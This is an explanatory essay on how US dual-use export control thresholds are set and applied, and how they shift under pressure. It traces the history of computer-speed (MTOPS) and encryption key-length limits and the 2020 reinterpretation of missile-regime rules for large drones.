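# Dual-use export control thresholds and AI models: how they are applied and how they shift under urgency

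## What is an export control threshold, and what can change about it?

Export controls are rules that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad. They cover weapons, but also civilian products that an army could use, such as machine tools, lasers, encryption programs and fast computers. These civilian products are called dual-use items. Most sales of them are harmless, so governments seldom control a whole class. Instead, they set a limit, called a threshold, on a property such as speed, range or accuracy, and require a license only for items beyond it. Since 2022 the United States has applied thresholds to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, and it later tried to extend them to AI models.

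The modern American system began in 1940, when Congress let the President control exports of military equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes how it developed. Early postwar controls served mainly to keep scarce goods at home and prices down. A 1949 act, aimed at the Soviet bloc, added foreign policy and national security as purposes. Today's regulations descend from a 1979 act, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave them a statutory basis with no expiry date. Few exports need a license. In 2019, about 13.7 percent of US exports by value were on the dual-use control list, and only 0.4 percent, some $6.3 billion, required one.

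### From an item to a license decision

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the dual-use system under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter who follows BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* has to establish five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

An export control check starts with the item. The Commerce Control List sorts goods, software and technology into entries, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Entry 6A007, for instance, covers gravity meters of a stated accuracy, which are of interest to both mineral prospectors and submarine navigators. Exporters classify their own products by comparing the data sheet with the technical parameters in an entry, and they are responsible for any mistakes. If no entry fits, the product goes into a residual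 class called EAR99. Exporters can also ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for a ruling, which it commits to giving within 14 calendar days.

The next step is to check the destination. Each entry gives one or more reasons for control, which for 6A007 are national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. A table called the Country Chart has a row for each country and a column for each reason, and an X where they meet means that the export needs a license. The same gravity meter may therefore need a license for one country but not for another. Crossing a threshold makes the license requirement depend on the destination, but does not by itself prohibit the export.

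End use and end user can create a license requirement even for an EAR99 item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024), the part of the EAR that covers end uses and end users, requires a license to export any item subject to the regulations if the exporter knows it will be used in certain nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work. The threshold can then apply to the customer's project. For example, an ordinary pump needs a license if it will help build a rocket or drone with a range of at least 300 kilometers in certain listed countries. It also needs one if the exporter knows it will go into a rocket there but cannot determine the range. For rockets meant to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, a license is required regardless of range.

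"Knowing" includes having reason to know. Exporters may rely on what a customer tells them until a warning sign appears, such as an order for 120-volt equipment from a country that runs on 220 volts. They then have a duty to inquire. Getting this wrong can be expensive. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, sold to a customer that BIS identified as an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. The university was on the Entity List, a public list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license. Cadence pleaded guilty and faced $140 million in penalties and forfeitures.

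Exporters do not always have to apply for a license when one is required, because the EAR contain license exceptions. These are standing permissions to export a controlled item without a license if the exporter meets stated conditions. One exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, allows exports of certain goods to low-risk countries, provided the foreign buyer first acknowledges the terms in writing. Exceptions generally do not lift the end-use controls, and none overrides an order that denies a named person export privileges.

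An exporter who finds no exception applies to BIS. The Congressional Research Service sets out the timetable:

- Within nine days BIS must act on the application: it may grant it, give notice of denial, ask for more information or refer it to other departments.
- State, Defense and Energy may review any application. They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and silence counts as no objection.
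- Disagreements go up through an operating committee, a committee of assistant secretaries and a board of cabinet secretaries, all within 90 days of registration. Certain actions stop the clock, and an appeal to the President has no deadline.

Officials judge the application under a review policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the application unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each export on its facts. Some categories have a presumption of approval. In 2019 BIS approved about 85 percent of nearly 33,000 applications for tangible items, denied just over 1 percent and returned the rest without action. The denial rate doesn't show how much trade the rules prevent, because exporters often know in advance which end users BIS will refuse, and many never apply.

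### Controls on knowledge, letters to single companies and foreign supply

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. If a laboratory in Texas shows controlled design data to an Indian engineer, the disclosure counts as an export to India, and the laboratory needs a license if sending the same data to India would require one. Deemed exports include releases of source code, the form in which programmers write a program, but not object code, the form that a machine executes. Technology and software that are already public mostly fall outside the EAR, with exceptions for some encryption software and for files used to produce firearms.

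The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also impose a license requirement on one company without publishing a rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter. According to the bureau's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024), each letter specifies which items or activities now need a license, the review policy for applications and how to apply. A recipient who ignores the letter faces the same penalties as for violating any other license requirement. The grounds for a letter include weapons of mass destruction, military end uses and other activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

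The letter is designed to work quickly. In the nuclear and missile provisions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allows a designated official to give notice orally and follow it in writing within two working days. Goods already in transit may not continue until the exporter has a license. By contrast, BIS adds names to the Entity List by public notice, as it did with China National Offshore Oil Corporation in the Federal Register (2021), and the listing then binds everyone who trades under the EAR.

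Foreign availability, by contrast, is a reason to relax a control. If a buyer can get a comparable product elsewhere, an American control costs American firms the sale without protecting anyone. Congress has told the government to consider this since 1969. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four tests: the item must in fact be available to the country, come from a source outside the United States, be available in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective, and be of comparable quality. Comparable quality includes matching performance thresholds. For countries on an old list that includes China and Russia, sufficient quantity means enough to meet the country's military needs.

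When a company files a claim and BIS accepts it for assessment, the Secretary of Commerce has four months to decide. If the finding is positive, the Secretary drops the national security control or approves the license in question, unless there is a foreign policy reason to deny the license or the President overrides the finding on national security grounds. A President who overrides the finding must then negotiate with the supplier countries to cut off the other source. The procedure applies only to items controlled for national security, and it excludes encryption products that moved from the munitions list in 1996. Its text is still based on the 1979 act, which Congress repealed in 2018 while keeping the existing regulations in force.

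### Munitions rules and international lists

Weapons are regulated separately, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers with its own US Munitions List. Nearly everything on that list needs an export license because of what it is, regardless of the buyer. Makers of listed items must register and pay a yearly fee even if they never export. A foreign product containing even one ITAR component, whatever its value, needs State Department approval before it is sent on to another country. By contrast, most foreign products with dual-use parts are not subject to the EAR if controlled American content is 25 percent or less.

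Which control list covers an item can therefore matter more than any numerical threshold in that list. After the Obama administration moved many less sensitive parts from the munitions list to the Commerce list, the State Department's yearly caseload fell by 56 percent between 2010 and 2018, and BIS processed about 55 percent more licenses. The combined total fell from 104,133 to 71,294, according to the Congressional Research Service, partly because the new Strategic Trade Authorization exception removed the need for some licenses.

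Many of the thresholds on the Commerce list come from agreements among supplier countries. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which was approved in 1996 and had 42 members in 2021, agree to control the items on a munitions list and a dual-use list, and they exchange information about transfers. Each member decides its own licenses, unlike in CoCom, the Cold War committee that Wassenaar replaced, where one member could block another's export. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement formed in 1987, with 35 members. They are expected to restrain exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms to a range of 300 kilometers, and of the equipment and know-how to make them. The guidelines call for "a strong presumption to deny" exports in the most sensitive class, Category I, and give members more latitude with Category II.

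### Seven ways in which a control can shift

A threshold is only one part of an export control. Officials can change what the control does in practice without changing the threshold, and seven kinds of change recur.

1. The number. A government raises or lowers the limit and leaves the rest of the rule alone, as Washington did in the 1990s with computer speeds and the length of encryption keys.
2. The quantity measured. Officials replace the yardstick, which can move products across the line although the products are the same; for advanced chips the present US yardstick is total processing performance (TPP), operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which applicants add up chip by chip in the version of the rules that CustomsMobile reproduces.
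3. The reading of the item's category. An item comes to count as a different sort of thing, or passes to a different list: an interim final rule of July 2026 completes the transfer of certain firearm sound suppressors from the ITAR to the EAR.
4. The review policy. In January 2026 some advanced chips still needed a license, but BIS went from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exporters who meet security, testing and production criteria.
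5. An exception or waiver. Here the restriction stays on the books and officials set it aside for a class of exports, a country or a period, as BIS did for Syria in September 2025 when it made eight license exceptions available.
6. An order to a single company. In June 2026 a letter to the AI developer Anthropic brought export controls to bear on a model that was already on sale.
7. A decision not to enforce. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and some model weights, yet by mid-2026 it had not formally removed the rule and was simply not enforcing it.

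The Syrian, chip, suppressor and non-enforcement examples all come from Miller & Chevalier, whose review covers only eighteen months and the few weeks that followed. One measure can combine several kinds of change. The January 2026 rule on civil drones, for example, eased controls on some drones that fly for less than an hour and made others, including certain crop sprayers, eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization.

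The kinds of change also differ in how easily an outsider can see them. A new number or metric appears in the published regulations, but an "is informed" letter may be known only to its recipient, and an unenforced rule looks the same from outside as an enforced one. Anyone who tracks only the thresholds will therefore miss many changes. An "is informed" letter adds a license requirement and non-enforcement removes one, while the other five kinds can tighten or loosen controls.

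### What counts as urgency

Many shifts happen because products improve, foreign suppliers catch up or governments bargain, rather than because of haste. In September 2025, BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended its controls to companies at least half owned by listed parties. Less than two months later, BIS postponed the effective date to November 10, 2026, as a concession in trade negotiations with China.

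Urgency here means a claim that delay itself has serious consequences, which officials or companies give as their reason for departing from the ordinary procedure. The claim may be false, and even if it is true, it may not justify the particular departure.

It also differs from a legal emergency. Congress let the dual-use statute lapse in 1994, and successive Presidents kept the system running until 2018 by declaring national emergencies, except for ten months in 2000 and 2001. For nearly 24 years, a declared emergency was the normal legal basis for routine licensing, and the ordinary deadlines still applied.

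Those deadlines help test a claim of urgency. The rules set two weeks for a classification, up to 90 days for a disputed license and four months for a foreign availability finding. Actual times can be longer, and Miller & Chevalier report that BIS processed applications more slowly, on average, in 2025 and early 2026 than before. When a company complains that there is no time for a license, it matters whether the prescribed procedure is too slow for the case or the agency has fallen behind, because more staff would clear a backlog without any change to the control.

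Urgency can tighten a control. An official who believes a shipment is about to reach a weapons program can telephone the exporter and stop the shipment in transit. BIS can also put an unlisted item under a temporary classification, the 0Y521 series, while it decides where the item belongs. It did this in January 2020 for software that automates the analysis of satellite and other geospatial imagery. Urgency can also loosen a control, such as when an ally at war needs equipment before a review could finish, or when a company argues that a foreign rival will take the market before the company's license arrives.

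Mistakenly restricting an export is easier to correct than mistakenly allowing one. BIS can withdraw a restriction, although the customer may have found another supplier by then. It can do much less about technical knowledge that has already left the country.

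## What happened to the limits on computers and encryption?

Fast computers and strong encryption became ordinary civilian products while the United States was still trying to keep them from its adversaries. The government used a numerical limit to control exports of each. It raised the limit on computer speed almost a thousandfold between the start of 1994 and early 2002. It kept the limit on encryption keys at 40 bits for most of the 1990s, then allowed 56 bits under certain conditions, and in January 2000 stopped using key length to decide most exports.

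### Measuring a computer in MTOPS

Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled nearly every computer bound for a communist country. Personal computers made that impractical, because manufacturers worldwide were producing millions of them and nobody could track each one to its user. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments, recounts that Commerce lifted controls on a first group of personal computers, including the IBM PC-XT, in January 1985.

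From then on, officials had to separate ordinary computers from supercomputers. Under a 1984 arrangement with Japan, the other main supplier, they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines and added new ones that exceeded 100 million arithmetic operations a second. They never published the terms, and manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a single threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

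The MTOPS rating starts with the number of operations each processor could theoretically perform per second. It then adjusts for word length, the number of bits the processor handles at once, much as the present measure for AI chips does. The adjustment factor is 1/3 + L/96, where L is the word length, so it is 1 for a 64-bit processor and 2/3 for a 32-bit processor. The formula then combines the results for all the processors in the machine. Because the rating depends only on hardware, an engineer could calculate it from the design without running a program.

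The rating's simplicity made it inaccurate. *Export Controls* (2000), one of a series of audits by the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, found that the rating depended heavily on a processor's clock rate. It ignored how fast the machine fetched data from memory and how well its parts were connected. Officials, manufacturers and academics who met in 1997 concluded that the real performance of delivered machines varied by a factor of two from what the rating implied.

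The limit soon covered machines that few people considered supercomputers. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee urged him to raise the limit because the company's products now exceeded it. His administration wanted a new limit of 2,000 MTOPS and settled with Japan on 1,500.

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no license; tier 2 had a high limit; and tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq, faced a near-total ban. The disputes were about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions of the limit from 1993 to January 2002, and *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives several of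 the dates.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS (tier 3 from 1996) | Details | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Agreed with Japan; published in the Federal Register on February 6, 1992 | Goodman and colleagues |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Published in the Federal Register on February 24 | Goodman and colleagues |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | First limits under the tier system | GAO |
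| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Date of announcement | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Advance notice to Commerce still needed above 12,500 | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | One limit for civilian and military buyers, effective at once | GAO |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tiers 1 and 2 merged | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Effective March 5 | McLoughlin and Fergusson |

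The rise from 195 to 190,000 is a factor of about 974, or nearly ten doublings, but it was very uneven. The civilian level for tier 3 stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years. It then rose from 12,300 to 190,000, more than fifteenfold, in the thirty months to January 2002.

Not all of these steps changed the control list. Commerce told GAO in 2002 that the US threshold still matched the 28,000 MTOPS agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and that a license exception covered exports to tier 3 countries up to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO replied that the exception had the same practical effect as raising the threshold, since computers below 190,000 MTOPS no longer needed a license. Other Wassenaar members complained that the United States had raised its limit alone. Some of them had no such exceptions.

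### The range in which a limit can work

Goodman and colleagues wanted a method for choosing the number that others could check and repeat. They argued that a limit on computers makes sense only if three premises hold: some problems of great importance to national security require a fast computer, some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to use one, and such computers have features that allow governments to control them. The first two premises are needed to justify the limit, and the third to enforce it.

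The premises yield a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the speed of the best machine that governments cannot control or the best machine that countries of concern already have, whichever is faster. A large supercomputer that needs the manufacturer's engineers is fairly easy to track, unlike a small workstation that thousands of customers buy through dealers and can upgrade themselves by adding processors. The authors assumed that a product's market takes up to two years to mature, after which the original vendor may no longer know where replaced machines have gone.

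To find the upper bound, they asked engineers and military users for the smallest machine on which each job was still worth doing. The answer often depended on how soon the users needed results. A code-breaker who needs a key within 24 hours gets little from a computer that takes a month, and an aircraft designer works better with results overnight than next week. The researchers drew each application as a stalactite on a chart of computer speeds, with its tip at the minimum. That minimum tends to fall as programmers improve their methods, while the speed of uncontrollable computers rises. Once those computers reach an application's minimum, export controls can no longer deny a country the computing it needs for that job. For example, McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an often-cited account that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray, which had about a quarter of the speed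 of later mass-produced multiprocessor machines.

The study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS for mid-1995 and projected that it would rise to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of military research applications began at around 7,000. A second group, at around 10,000, included battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles. A limit of 3,000 would therefore have covered machines that could no longer be controlled, while a limit of 9,000 would have freed machines powerful enough for the first group. Between 5,000 and 7,000, the government could set a cautious limit near the bottom of the range or free more sales, with little military harm, by setting one nearer the top.

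The January 1996 civilian limit of 7,000 fits this analysis, but the limit of 2,000 for military buyers doesn't, because the study had called everything below 4,000 uncontrollable. Officials could neither explain to GAO how they had arrived at 2,000 nor produce any documents. One could still defend a lower limit for military buyers, since a seller can refuse a known customer even when it can't track every machine.

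GAO also criticized the study's evidence. The study said that a product becomes hard to track once enough units are in use, but its figures for "enough" ranged from 200 to several thousand. It said that the cost of stopping leaks had become intolerable but did not estimate that cost. Its assignment included foreign countries' ability to use fast computers for military work, but it discussed only American uses. The principal author answered that the US government did not collect the necessary information systematically. The study had taken about three months, and it recommended better data and a new review at least every year.

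These gaps are serious, but they concern the inputs rather than the method. One early forecast also held up. The Stanford group had predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997, and in 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, said that this had happened. A second study that year, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker. There were many military applications, but it had become difficult to find any that were extremely important, within the reach of a country of concern, and dependent on a computer that governments could still control.

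### Congress asks for reasons

The 1996 rules left exporters, instead of officials, to judge whether a buyer in China or Russia was civilian or military. Licenses for computer exports fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997. Some companies misjudged their buyers or did not try to check them. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. A Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems machine to a weapons research institute of the Chinese army, which later returned it.

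Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, passed in late 1997. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* traces the new duties to these sales. Exporters had to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and if any of the reviewing departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a license. Commerce also had to check on the machines after delivery. The President could raise the notification threshold only after sending Congress a report and waiting six months. The report had to cover the foreign availability of computers between the old and new thresholds, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security.

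An increase in the notification level could take effect only six months after the administration told Congress, which was a long time in the computer market. The administration told Congress of one increase in July 1999 and announced the next on February 1, 2000, when the wait ended. The February changes took effect on August 14, and the administration announced another increase on August 30. The license limit could rise immediately, as it did that August, but the notification level lagged behind, so exporters still had to report computers that no longer needed a license. In October 2000 Congress shortened the wait to 60 days, and the January 2002 increase took effect in about two months.

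GAO thought Congress was not getting the analysis it had asked for. GAO's *Export Controls* review of the July 1999 increase noted that the government justified it by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", terms that the government had not clearly defined and that appeared in neither law nor regulation. For the August 2000 increase, GAO found that the President's report covered 22 military applications, while the 1998 Stanford study it relied on listed 172 that ran at or below the new limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the January 2001 increase was also inadequately justified.

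The increase in the limit to 190,000 MTOPS shows how a warning about delay can replace an assessment. In August 2001 an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, asked for a higher limit. It told Defense officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would win the sales if the limit stayed the same. The President's report repeated the forecast and named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten and found that, as of May 2002, only Unisys was making such a server. Some of the others planned none before 2003 and some planned none at all, because software and customers were lacking. Japan, the other leading exporter, had sold no computers of this class to China, Russia or India in 2001.

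Commerce had a formal procedure for testing such a claim, the foreign availability assessment, but did not carry one out. Officials told GAO that the industry had made its case informally and that the department lacked the resources. There was also little sign that the controls were holding back sales. In 2001 Commerce received 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one.

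The State Department conceded gaps in the President's report but defended the decision. Its main argument was that people could link many ordinary computers into a cluster that works on one problem. GAO had reported in 2000 that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, and that this made controls on single machines ineffective. Commerce now quoted that passage back to GAO. GAO answered that clusters were slower on some problems and took a lot of work to run without a vendor's software, and that an October 2001 Defense Department analysis had reached a similar view. Defense Department officials were divided, however, and some believed that clusters could already exceed 190,000 MTOPS.

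GAO's two positions are compatible. In 2000, a determined country could assemble a computer for itself that was well over the limit of 28,000. But the best cluster GAO had documented was well under 190,000, so raising the limit that far let buyers get computers they could not easily build.

The other bound, based on military uses, played almost no part in the decision. The officials who prepared the report said they had based the number on the market and their view of what they could control, not on military uses. Evidence on those uses was available from a 2001 Energy Department study, which found that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs, which GAO took as a reason to study what China or Russia could do with them. The State Department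 thought the same figure showed how little any remaining control could protect, and added that most weapons design was already possible on uncontrolled machines, only a little more slowly.

By then few people defended MTOPS. It stayed in use partly because the 1998 act was written in terms of it, as Commerce pointed out to GAO. Proposed replacements included counting processors and controlling the high-speed connections between computers. An advisory committee had examined three other measures, but none solved the problem of clusters. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members adopted a new measure, adjusted peak performance. It counts additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second. It multiplies the count by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at a time, and by 0.3 for others. The resulting unit is the weighted teraflop.

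The United States set its limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006. Ordinary processors have a weight of 0.3, so the limit for machines that use them was 2.5 trillion operations a second. The old limit of 190,000 MTOPS was about 0.19 trillion, if the two kinds of operation are treated as roughly equal. The change of unit therefore also raised the limit for these machines more than tenfold, though the different units make the increase hard to see. The government again cited foreign availability, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the report to Congress did not fully address what the 1998 act required.

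### Forty bits, then fifty-six

Computer controls were meant to slow down military uses such as code-breaking. The limit on encryption complemented them by keeping foreign codes weak enough for American agencies to break.

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number, the key. Someone without the key can try every possible one, and each added bit doubles the number of possibilities. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 2^56, about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many. A computer that tests a million keys a second would try every 40-bit key in under 13 days and every 56-bit key in about 2,280 years. On average, it would find the right key halfway through.

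In the early 1990s American law classed encryption products as munitions, and the State Department licensed their export with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to quickly approve mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. Companies such as Netscape then sold a strong version of their browsers at home and a 40-bit version abroad. But in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit Netscape message in eight days on borrowed computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations.

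President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce list by Executive Order 13026 in November 1996, but encryption was still treated differently from other dual-use items. Clinton declared in the order that encryption exports could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad, so encryption exporters could not use the foreign availability procedure.

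For two years, the new rules let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they committed to developing key recovery, a system in which a third party keeps a key, or the means to reconstruct it, so that investigators with legal authority can read the messages. Approval lasted six months at a time and depended on progress. The government was offering a higher limit on key length in return for a different kind of access to messages. Many foreign customers had little reason to buy encryption that an American agency might be able to unlock.

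The 56-bit figure came from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, demonstrated a DES-breaking machine it had built for less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second and found the key to a challenge message in 56 hours. At that rate, trying every 56-bit key would take just over nine days, and trying every 40-bit key would take about 12 seconds. A software company could offer 128-bit keys at almost no extra cost, and trying all of them would take the same machine around 10^20 years.

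Two months later the government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit exports. The timing suggests that the machine influenced the decision, although companies had been pressing for the change for years and the two-year offer was about to run out. In December 1998 the Wassenaar members agreed to control mass-market encryption only above 64 bits. In January 2000 Commerce allowed exports of encryption products of any key length, after a one-time technical review, to non-government customers everywhere except seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. Government customers outside those seven countries could buy retail products. Anyone could post publicly available source code online after sending Commerce a copy or the web address.

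### Source code in court

While the key lengths were changing, several plaintiffs challenged the licensing system itself. The State Department had allowed the export of the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which included printed program code, but required a license to export a disk containing the same code. The engineer Philip Karn sued over the disk, and a federal judge in Washington ruled against him in 1996.

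Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, was more successful. He sued in 1995 because the government required a license to publish an encryption program he had written. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and that the munitions rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. After encryption controls moved to the Commerce Department, she reached the same conclusion about the new rules.

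A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, two to one, in May 1999. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion over what cryptographers could publish. It also objected that the rules set no deadline for applications referred to the President and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court. The judges limited their holding to source code rather than extending it to all software.

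The court withdrew that opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the January 2000 rules came out before the rehearing. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. But it also said that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, and it sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules. Neither appeals court left a ruling that the government may not control software exports, but the cases made it riskier to defend a licensing system that covered published research.

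### Whether the limits simply failed

Since 1985, the policy on computers had been to release mass-market machines from control and restrict the fastest, so a rising limit was part of the design. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart found few examples of successful covert acquisition during the Cold War, and thought the controls had worked better than anyone could reasonably have expected. The histories of computer and encryption controls are often told the same way: officials picked a number, the market passed it and the control collapsed. For computers, that account is only partly right.

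Defenders can also cite later evidence from GAO's *Export Controls* testimony on its 1998 work. American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in tier 3, and those countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. When GAO asked the agencies whether countries of concern had secretly upgraded exported machines past the limit, they supplied no evidence that this had happened. A country that had to build its own cluster needed more labor to build and run it, and the result was less reliable. This supports the claim that controls slowed these countries, at least until the late 1990s. But there is no estimate of how long any weapons program was delayed, because the Defense Department had not assessed what foreign militaries did with their computers.

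Encryption was a harder case from the start. The Stanford framework leaves almost no room for a limit on it. The NSA began to have difficulty somewhere above 40 bits, but programs with 128-bit keys were already circulating abroad in the early 1990s and could be copied for free, so anyone determined to use strong encryption could get it. Exporters could also use the exemption for print. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a printed edition of the source code for PGP, a popular encryption program, and rebuilt the program outside the United States.

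Most people are not that determined, though, and use whatever comes with their browser. For them the 40-bit limit did work for several years, which is the best argument that it gave intelligence agencies more time. Any proof of what the agencies gained remains secret, but some of the harm is public. Many web servers kept supporting the old export-grade encryption long after the rules had changed. In 2015, researchers showed with the FREAK and Logjam attacks that an intruder could force modern connections to use it, including those of American users.

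Requirements to give the government information outlasted the numerical limits. After January 2000, encryption companies still had to submit many products for review and report certain sales. Commerce gradually trimmed these duties, and in 2021 dropped the notice requirement for most public source code, but it did not abolish them. For computers, the 1998 act required advance notice, which gave officials a chance to stop a sale, and visits after delivery. The visits were less useful because inspectors could confirm where a computer was but not what it was calculating, and by early 2002 more than 700 checks in China were still outstanding.

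## How were the limits on satellites, drones and missiles reinterpreted?

Since 2020, the United States has changed three times how it applies the main international limit on missile exports. The limit itself is still a range of 300 kilometers with a payload of 500 kilograms, whereas Washington raised the computer limit mostly by announcing new numbers. Commercial satellites have a similar history. Presidents approved launches one at a time, and Congress then moved the whole class to another control list. For satellite images, officials eventually tied the limit to what foreign companies were already selling.

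### Why a missile rule covered drones

The founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) wanted to slow the spread of vehicles that could deliver a nuclear weapon. Category I of the regime covers rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers, along with their major subsystems, such as engines and guidance sets. Five hundred kilograms was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometers was the distance at which neighboring rivals might use one.

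The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* set a strong presumption of denial for Category I exports, whatever their purpose. Members may approve one only on "rare occasions", after the buyer's government has given binding assurances and the seller's government has taken responsibility for ensuring that the item is put to its stated use. They may not export factories for making Category I systems at all. But the decision on any other item "remains the sole and sovereign judgement of the Government" concerned, so no other member can veto a sale.

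The MTCR Guidelines exclude manned aircraft, so they do not restrict exports of the F-16 fighter, which can carry a nuclear bomb much farther than 300 kilometers. They cover unmanned aircraft because cruise missiles are unmanned aircraft. A limit based only on range and payload cannot distinguish a single-use cruise missile from a reusable reconnaissance drone. The drafters did not try to distinguish them, and listed target and reconnaissance drones in the same entry as cruise missiles. A smaller drone that can fly 300 kilometers but cannot carry 500 kilograms that far falls into the less strict Category II.

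Analysts disagree about how much danger large drones add. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), experts have warned for at least 25 years that a hostile government could turn some drones into cruise missiles or borrow their technology. RAND, a research institute that does much work for the US military, played down this risk in reports from 2014 and 2018. It is unclear whether any country has tried to acquire drones for that purpose.

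### The 2020 decision: slower than 800 kilometers per hour

The United States first tried to change the rule by agreement. Van Diepen (2018), in *Remarks for CNS-ACA MTCR 30th Year Event*, recalled that members had rejected an American proposal more than ten years earlier to take some drones out of Category I. Van Diepen, who had worked on the regime for some 22 years as a US official, thought the proposal had been premature. The United States tried again with a white paper in 2017 and a proposed text in March 2018. Under that text, drones below a certain maximum speed would count as Category II. The text also included a method for determining that speed and defined "cruise missile" so that slow cruise missiles would not qualify for Category II.

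Christopher Ford, the State Department official in charge of nonproliferation, gave the fullest official account in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020). He writes that MTCR members discussed the plan at five meetings of technical experts, two meetings of a smaller policy forum and two full plenaries. Many supported it, but the MTCR changes its rules only by consensus, and some members would not agree.

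On July 24, 2020, the White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary on Unmanned Aerial Systems Exports* announced that the United States, acting alone, would use its national discretion to treat a selected group of Category I drones that cannot exceed 800 kilometers per hour as Category II. The group included the Predator and Reaper, made by General Atomics, and Northrop Grumman's Global Hawk. All of them still met the 300-kilometer, 500-kilogram definition of Category I, but the Trump administration changed the review policy for this group by declaring in advance that the presumption of denial had been overcome. BIS added the change to its rules for civil drones in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept it.

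Ford defended the legality of the reinterpretation by analogy with a criminal trial, where a presumption of innocence that no evidence could defeat would be a rule, not a presumption. He argued that governments had come to treat the presumption of denial as a flat ban, and that the Guidelines do not support this. He cited the clause on sovereign judgment and the fact that the drafters wrote a ban for only one item, production facilities.

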